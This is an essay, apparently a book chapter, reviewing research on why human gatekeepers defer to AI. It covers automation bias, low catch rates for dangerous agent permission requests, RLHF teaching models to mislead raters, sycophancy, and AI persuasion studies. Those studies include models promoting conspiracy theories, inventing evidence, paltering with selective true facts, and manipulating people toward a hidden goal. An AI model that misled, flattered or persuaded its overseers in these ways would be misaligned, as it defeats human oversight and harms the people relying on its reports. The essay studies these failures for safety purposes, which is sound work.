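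The advice contradicted a participant's first answer on 39% of trials, or about 15 times per person. Participants switched on 58% of those trials, even though the adviser was no more accurate than they were. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, so switching gained them almost nothing.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious switched very slightly less, though they should have switched more if seeing a mind made people compliant. The correlation was *r* = −0.10, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.01, meaning that 1% of the variation in switching goes with the consciousness ratings.

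The results are strong evidence against the idea that people who see more consciousness in a chatbot take more of its advice, but no real evidence that they take less. The correlation was negative, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to just below zero. Bayes factors compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one, but only about twice as probable if there was no correlation as if there was one in either direction.

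People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. In the fitted model, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with a switching rate roughly three percentage points higher. People who credited it with more capacity for experience took its advice somewhat less often. The researchers suggest that people might see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, but they didn't test this. Consciousness ratings reflect both dimensions, so the two tendencies could roughly cancel out, which would explain the weak overall correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking.

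A questionnaire alone would have given the opposite impression. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (*r* = 0.25), but they didn't act on that trust.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people follow it, at least when it gives factual advice. An organisation worried about reviewers deferring to AI would be looking for the wrong thing if it screened them for sentimentality about machines. An engineer who thinks an agent is brilliant but has no feelings is more likely to approve its changes without proper review than one who greets it politely.

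### What the correlation leaves open

The study compared different people, who varied in more than how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. More frequent users of companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less of its advice. If something else about these users makes them ignore advice on geography, it could hide a real tendency for people to follow advice more when they see the system as conscious. The comparison also doesn't show how one person's response to advice would change if they came to see more of a mind in the same system, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did over a month.

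Randomised experiments avoid the first problem, and the most relevant one supports the same conclusion. In their second study, Chen and colleagues followed the videos with eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it barely affected how often they agreed with Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, against 75.8% for people who had seen no video, a difference easily explained by chance. The machine video helped when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. People who had seen that video were then less likely than the others to accept Theta's answer, although they still accepted it 57% of the time.

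The month-long trial fits less neatly, because participants with relationship-seeking models scored 2.7 points higher out of 100 on a measure of reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Talking about personal matters rather than politics raised the same measure by 8.6 points. Participants reported their own reliance, and the ChatGPT study shows how far such reports can differ from behaviour. Still, the results suggest that attachment could matter more for personal decisions than for quiz questions, a possibility Colombatto and colleagues raise themselves.

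Accepting an answer also differs from granting a request. Believing that ChatGPT could suffer gave participants no reason to change their answer about whether Colombia has more people than Germany. But if an agent asked to keep running, its apparent capacity to suffer would be a reason to agree. The quiz can't predict how a gatekeeper would respond to that request. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people had to switch a robot off, and from cases like that of the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

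## Accepting what the machine says without checking

People also follow machines that nobody thinks have minds, even when they feel no affection for the machine and it offers no persuasive argument. Psychologists named this tendency automation bias in the 1990s, after finding that pilots would obey a warning system without checking their other instruments. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight.

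People start to accept a machine's output without checking when the machine is nearly always right. Suppose an agent makes one bad request in every thousand, and its user answers sixty requests a day. Even if the user checks each one carefully, more than three working weeks will pass, on average, before they find a bad one. Checking takes effort and almost never finds anything, so the user does less of it. At first this makes no difference, because the agent is still nearly always right, so the user gets no sign that the safeguard is gone.

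When the aid fails, people make two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the aid recommended it. The hospital engineer makes an error of omission if the agent's summary leaves out the new access rule and she never looks for it. She makes an error of commission if the summary recommends approving the rule and she approves it despite the security scanner's warning.

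### Following the computer instead of the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on these errors in 1999. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half of the students had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the researchers told these students the computer could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. The computer failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

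On average, the students with the computer missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, while those without a computer missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the computer's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and only one student resisted all six.

The students underestimated the computer, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed it even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. A notice saying that an AI can make mistakes may therefore achieve very little, since these students already knew that their computer made them.

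Yet students who had the computer did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the computer failed. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally. But if each of those six errors had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the computer would have done more harm than good. Organisations appoint gatekeepers because a few errors do far more harm than the rest, so average accuracy is the wrong way to judge a gatekeeper.

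Professional experience doesn't remove the bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to act on. Skitka suggested to the magazine that people like to take shortcuts. People also work less hard when they share a task, and this seems to apply even when they share it with a computer.

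People make errors of commission in at least two ways. Some never look at the other instruments, while others look but give more weight to the computer. Later experiments suggest that people can also look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Designing a gate to show contrary evidence more prominently would therefore help the people who don't look, but it might do nothing for the rest.

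A moving robot can have a similar effect. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people who had seen how a robot behaved in an ordinary task would follow it when fire alarms and artificial smoke went off. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants may have guessed that there was no fire, or thought that the experiment required them to follow, so this is weak evidence about real fires. But it fits the idea that people stop deferring when they notice an error while deciding what to do, and that knowing in general that the machine is fallible isn't enough.

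### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A chatbot usually gives reasons for what it says, unlike a cockpit warning, which only indicates what is wrong. Those reasons could help people catch the chatbot's errors or could make the errors more convincing.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For each case, they could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation along with their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

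Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if performance on the other half was unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot. But the comparison group had good advice, and no group worked without advice. Some of the gap may be help the first group didn't get, and the trial can't show whether those physicians would have done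 better alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included participants who had no AI. They used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people say ten cents, but the answer is five.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions like this, and two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These percentages measure the effect of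 having the chatbot available, because they include all the questions, and people with access opened it on only about half of them.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the surrender, because the wrong answer was also the one people tend to think of for themselves. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some people who agreed with the chatbot would surely have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong avoids this problem, because it takes those unaided mistakes into account.

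Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for those without it. In a later experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A gatekeeper's confidence after consulting an AI may therefore be poorly justified.

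That later experiment also tested whether motivation helps. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. But they still got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to answer alone. Few real gatekeepers get such quick feedback. An engineer who approves the wrong change, for example, doesn't find out within seconds. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave imposed a 30-second time limit, which made people less accurate but had no clear effect on how often they followed wrong advice.

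People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which fits the evidence that people who consider ChatGPT more intelligent take more of its advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers.

The 80% does not measure how often people accept AI errors in ordinary use. Shaw told PsyPost, for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that controlled puzzles show the effect cleanly but don't fully represent how people use AI, and that relying on AI often improves judgement. Chatbots usually answer famous puzzles correctly when researchers don't interfere with them, so trusting this one was reasonable, even though it led people to wrong answers.

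### What a 97% approval rate means

The best figures from a real gate come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

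It is tempting to conclude that users approve without looking. But the approval rate alone can't show that, because it also depends on how many requests deserved refusal. The share of requests that people refuse is

*r* = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

where *d* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* is the share of those that people catch, and *f* is the share of acceptable requests that they refuse anyway. Out of 1,000 requests, a 97% approval rate means 30 refusals. If 30 requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the gate worked perfectly. If 100 were dangerous and users refused 30 of them, 70 got through. And if only five were dangerous, users could have approved all five and refused 30 harmless commands for reasons of taste.

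Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would catch a dangerous permission request. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what we would expect if attention falls as people see more harmless requests.

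Most of the requests that users refuse in ordinary use are probably harmless. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused no harmless ones, 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate. That is hard to believe of a tool that professionals use every day. Users probably refuse most of them because they would rather do the job another way.

A user who catches few dangerous commands may still go for months without any evidence that something is wrong. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a user who answered 100 approval requests a day and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would let one through about every 116 working days.

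The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so real developers may do better. The 13.6% also comes from people hurrying through a list of requests, and somebody who read each one carefully would presumably catch many more. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that a previous version of the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and warned that it was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high.

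Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission requests. This is plausible, because a plan comes up once and concerns something the user cares about, while permission requests arrive by the dozen in the middle of other work. But plans may also deserve rejection more often.

About 62% of users have either used a mode that skips the agent's permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which give it very broad control of a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

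### Asking the machine to decide

Some people deliberately ask an AI to make decisions that depend on their own values, then act on what it tells them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on their values.

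Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds was more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health.

In the conversations that raised concern about moral judgement, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely disputed the answer. Other users asked Claude to write personal messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some came back to say that they regretted it and that the words hadn't sounded like them. These people had read the answer closely and wanted somebody else to decide, so a reminder to pay attention would not have helped them.

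The ratings measure risk, and actual harm is harder to see in a transcript. The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had taken an action that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since most people who regret taking an AI's advice don't go back to tell it. The ratings are also rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

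The rate for software development was under 1%. This is consistent with the evidence about permission requests, because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations and didn't count help with technical tasks as taking over a decision. They would not have flagged a developer who approved a hundred commands without reading them.

### When approval becomes the reward

The people who judge a model's answers during training can make all of these mistakes too. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict their verdicts, then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards the main model for answers that people would approve, even though the developer wants correct answers.

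Suppose a share *q* of the model's answers are correct, and that raters approve a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Their overall approval rate is

*A* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Training optimizes the share of answers that raters approve, which can rise because the model becomes more accurate or because its errors become harder to spot. If half of the answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 60% overall. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% would lift overall approval to 70%, but so would raising approval of wrong answers from 40% to 60%, without correcting a single answer. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because raters approve some wrong answers that happen to look right, and training then makes similar answers more common.

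In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real raters. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

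The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one built from judgements of this task and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. In all three set-ups, approval rose much more than correctness, which hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
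| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The raters put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on average against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater thought of. Its wrong answers to the questions came with more consistent arguments and more believable evidence, some of it invented.

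When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the training method was otherwise the same. For the programs, though, the researchers used a stand-in for human verdicts rather than a prediction of them. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a standard set, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote simple tests. This reward agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another. The models were small even for 2024, and developers can now check many programs automatically. Human feedback still matters most where no automatic check exists, which is also where it is hard to measure how many wrong answers the raters are approving.

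Users' ratings may also reward sycophancy. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as possibly distorting beliefs, Claude's most common error was endorsing what the user already thought, and it rarely made things up. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, replace moral judgement or take over decisions received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

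Users rated conversations higher than average even when they had visibly come to believe something false. They gave lower ratings than average when they had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. People can only mark down mistakes they notice, so training on these ratings would tend to reward the ones they miss. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the comparison doesn't show that the same user would have liked a more candid answer less.

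A further test suggests that the resulting models don't have to get worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over somebody's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answer that scored highest on a preference model (also called a reward model), which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often Claude took over the user's judgement. So the scores didn't simply reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they didn't counteract it either. A developer who rewards warmth could also get more sycophancy, since the two rose together in the month-long trial of friendlier and colder models.

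### When people ignore good advice

People, especially experts, also make the opposite error of distrusting a machine that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, but GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The physicians who had GPT-4 evidently missed most of that benefit. Some of them may have asked it poor questions, so distrust may not explain the whole gap.

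Newer trials show a similar shortfall even where AI helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but physicians using AI weren't reliably better than the AI alone. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 concludes, from medicine and other fields, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A person who can overrule a better system will sometimes do so when it is right, so adding a gatekeeper can make the average decision worse.

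Experts often have an understandable reason for not trusting AI. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) traces much of physicians' scepticism to chatbots that give a conclusion without showing where the evidence came from. Shaw and Nave also cite older research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, although other studies had found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks. In their own time-pressure experiment, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or not at all.

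*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, but sometimes rejected its correct answers and accepted its wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it cited a source that appeared to support it. When the physicians disagreed with the model and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time with such a source and 34% of the time without one. When the model was wrong, they resisted it 35% of the time with such a source and 92% of the time without one.

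When a physician and the model disagree and only one of them is right, the more common error depends on how often that is the model. Without a supporting source, physicians reject 66% of the good advice and accept 8% of the bad, so rejecting good advice is the more common error unless the model is right in fewer than about one in nine of these disagreements. With a supporting source, they reject 23% of the good advice and accept 65% of the bad, so accepting bad advice is the more common error unless the model is right in more than about three quarters of them. The citations may not account for the whole change, because answers with good sources may also differ from the others in other ways.

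Experts are therefore most likely to under-use an AI's advice when they have already formed an opinion and the AI offers little visible support for a different one. Specialists reading an AI's diagnosis are often in this position, and safety advisers reading an AI's case for releasing a model may be too. People are more likely to defer when they have no answer of their own, the explanation looks complete and approval takes one click, as with most permission requests and much code review.

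The less common error can be the more serious one. If a developer wrongly refuses a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way and the developer loses a minute. Wrongly approving a command that deletes a company's customer records could do thousands of times as much harm, so even a developer who refuses far too often may do most of the damage through a single careless approval.

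## How far an AI can change minds in conversation

A gatekeeper who defers to an AI may never ask for its reasons, but one who checks its work often will, as the hospital engineer did when she noticed the access rule. The AI's answer can change the gatekeeper's decision. The AI-box games couldn't show how persuasive an AI would be, because a person played the AI. Researchers have since measured how persuasive real models are, mostly by having them argue about politics with members of the public.

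### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments resemble those by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people rated a view from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. But the control group usually talks about something unrelated instead of reading one-sided cards, so a chatbot has less to beat. In its simplest form, the analysis fits the equation

*final rating* = *a* + *b* × *first rating* + *E*

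where *E* is zero for the control group and equals the persuasive effect for everybody else. Suppose people who start at 50 finish at 64 on average after talking to the persuader, and at 51 after talking about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is then 13 points. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's final ratings differ mainly for reasons that have nothing to do with the conversation.

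### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with increasingly skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

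The researchers first hired 132 members of the public as persuaders. They also held a tournament among 1,154 others and recruited 87 of the best. They then recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

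| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

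The argument from the AI-box games assumed that an AI could become more persuasive than the person who played the AI. That has now happened in text conversations between strangers. The result doesn't extend to speech or to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, and the researchers suggest that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they hired.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked with an AI, a canvasser or a control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide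 to real donations. That is fair, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is even further from approving the release of a model. But the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends to what people do, as well as how they answer on a rating scale.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that participants hadn't simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The fading does little to make gatekeepers more reliable, because a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly can still approve something permanent.

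### More words, more quickly

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the gap, the researchers made some of the AI models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait a similar time before sending them.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching raised their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). In an analysis that compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, the coached debaters' effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's, but it matched the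 restricted AI's (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

When restricted to human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good human debater. Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI was more persuasive because it gave people more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. They compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or AI model. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

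The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of claims goes with about the same gain. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims to the restricted AI's 12, which is about 1.6 doublings, and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The coached debaters made about 54% more claims than before, or 0.6 of a doubling. That predicts a gain of about 1.6 points, well within the interval for their actual gain.

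However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, so the debaters must have gone from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and did no better. Evidently the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the debaters had some other advantage.

The restriction also changed several things at once. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, but they are also easier to take in, and a wait of a minute and a half gives the reader time to think of objections. The researchers acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate what they read. They also can't tell whether each extra claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the reader, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiment therefore doesn't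 show whether more information would help a gatekeeper judge the case or only overwhelm them, but it does suggest that limiting the length of an agent's explanations might help gatekeepers.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no correlation with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

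### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg had already led a larger study of AI persuaders alone, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. It drew on nearly 77,000 UK participants and 91,000 conversations, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says the study covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues.

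Simon (2026) summarises the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The average effect was around 10 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single fixed message, depending on the model. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra persuasion training mattered more than size. Telling the models to give as much information as possible worked well, while adapting the argument to a person's attitudes and demographic details did very little.

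The weak effect of personalisation is mildly reassuring, because an agent that works with one engineer for months will learn a lot about her. But nobody seems to have tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it knows which explanations a person has accepted before, which is different from knowing their age and voting habits.

If training can make a fairly small model persuasive, developers can't assume a small model is harmless. They may also unintentionally train models to persuade. When Wen and colleagues rewarded small models for answers that raters approved, the models' wrong answers became more convincing.

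### Arguing for something false

A gatekeeper needs to be easier to persuade of true things than of false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true of people. The researchers asked 3,996 US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The study had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

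In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between these effects could easily be chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, the AI was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

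In the first experiment, large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory. Of these, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people couldn't have used their own impressions to tell a misleading AI from an honest one. They rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and thought its arguments were stronger. This may be partly because it was supporting a theory they already found half plausible.

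In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at arguing against the theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it promoted the theory but was only 64% as effective as before.

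The instruction helped a great deal, but the AI could still mislead people with mostly true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Even without the instruction, most of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were accurate, but it chose suggestive facts and left out the context. The researchers warn that paltering could threaten human oversight of AI, because checking individual claims won't expose it. For example, an engineer could confirm every sentence of an agent's explanation and still not learn that the faster search works without the patient records.

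The instruction also came from researchers who controlled the model and wanted it to be accurate. An AI with its own reasons to mislead might not follow such an instruction, and a developer who could rely on the AI to follow it would have less need for a gatekeeper.

A fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 was also told to raise belief, but it mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

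When the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers later told the participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. So people persuaded by an AI can change their minds back. But this correction came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false. For a gatekeeper to be corrected in time, a colleague would have to spot the problem before the approved action did its damage.

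Persuading people also didn't always lead them to act. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories greatly reduced willingness to share posts supporting the theories. Arguments for the theories increased it only slightly, if at all, even with models that had raised belief a lot. The researchers suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. This caution could help much more at gates where a named person has to defend the decision publicly than at a permission prompt that nobody else will see.

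### Manipulation and success

If an AI's persuasiveness came from manipulation, a monitor could look for manipulative language and warn the gatekeeper. Akbulut and colleagues tested the link between manipulation and persuasion by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They instructed it to use manipulative techniques with some participants and told it not to deceive others or invent misinformation. Another AI model then checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear.

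With the instruction to be manipulative, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% without it. But the extra cues didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions usually beat the information cards, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them. On health supplements, it reversed more preferences, while the version without the instruction was less effective than the cards at strengthening them. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

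This fits the evidence about information, since a model that supplies plenty of relevant facts doesn't need to frighten people to persuade them. It also means that a conversation free of obvious manipulation isn't necessarily safe. The eight cues don't cover every form of manipulation, and they might all miss an AI that misleads people by choosing its facts selectively.

### Arguing back

People also seem to defend their opinions less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued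 back less and were persuaded more.

Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its opinions as fixed or not really opinions at all. When we disagree with a person, we often look for objections because we hope to win that person over. Those objections also protect our own view, so we lose some of that protection when we don't look for them.

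People who think an AI has no opinions of its own may be less wary of its arguments, although many people would expect knowing they are talking to an AI to put them on their guard. This effect can differ from that of attributing a mind to the AI, because it doesn't require any sympathy for the AI. But the choice of when to exercise matters little, and few people mind losing an argument about it. An engineer has a practical reason to object to an agent's proposal, because the agent can revise it. She is probably more likely to argue back if her earlier objections led to useful changes.

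### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

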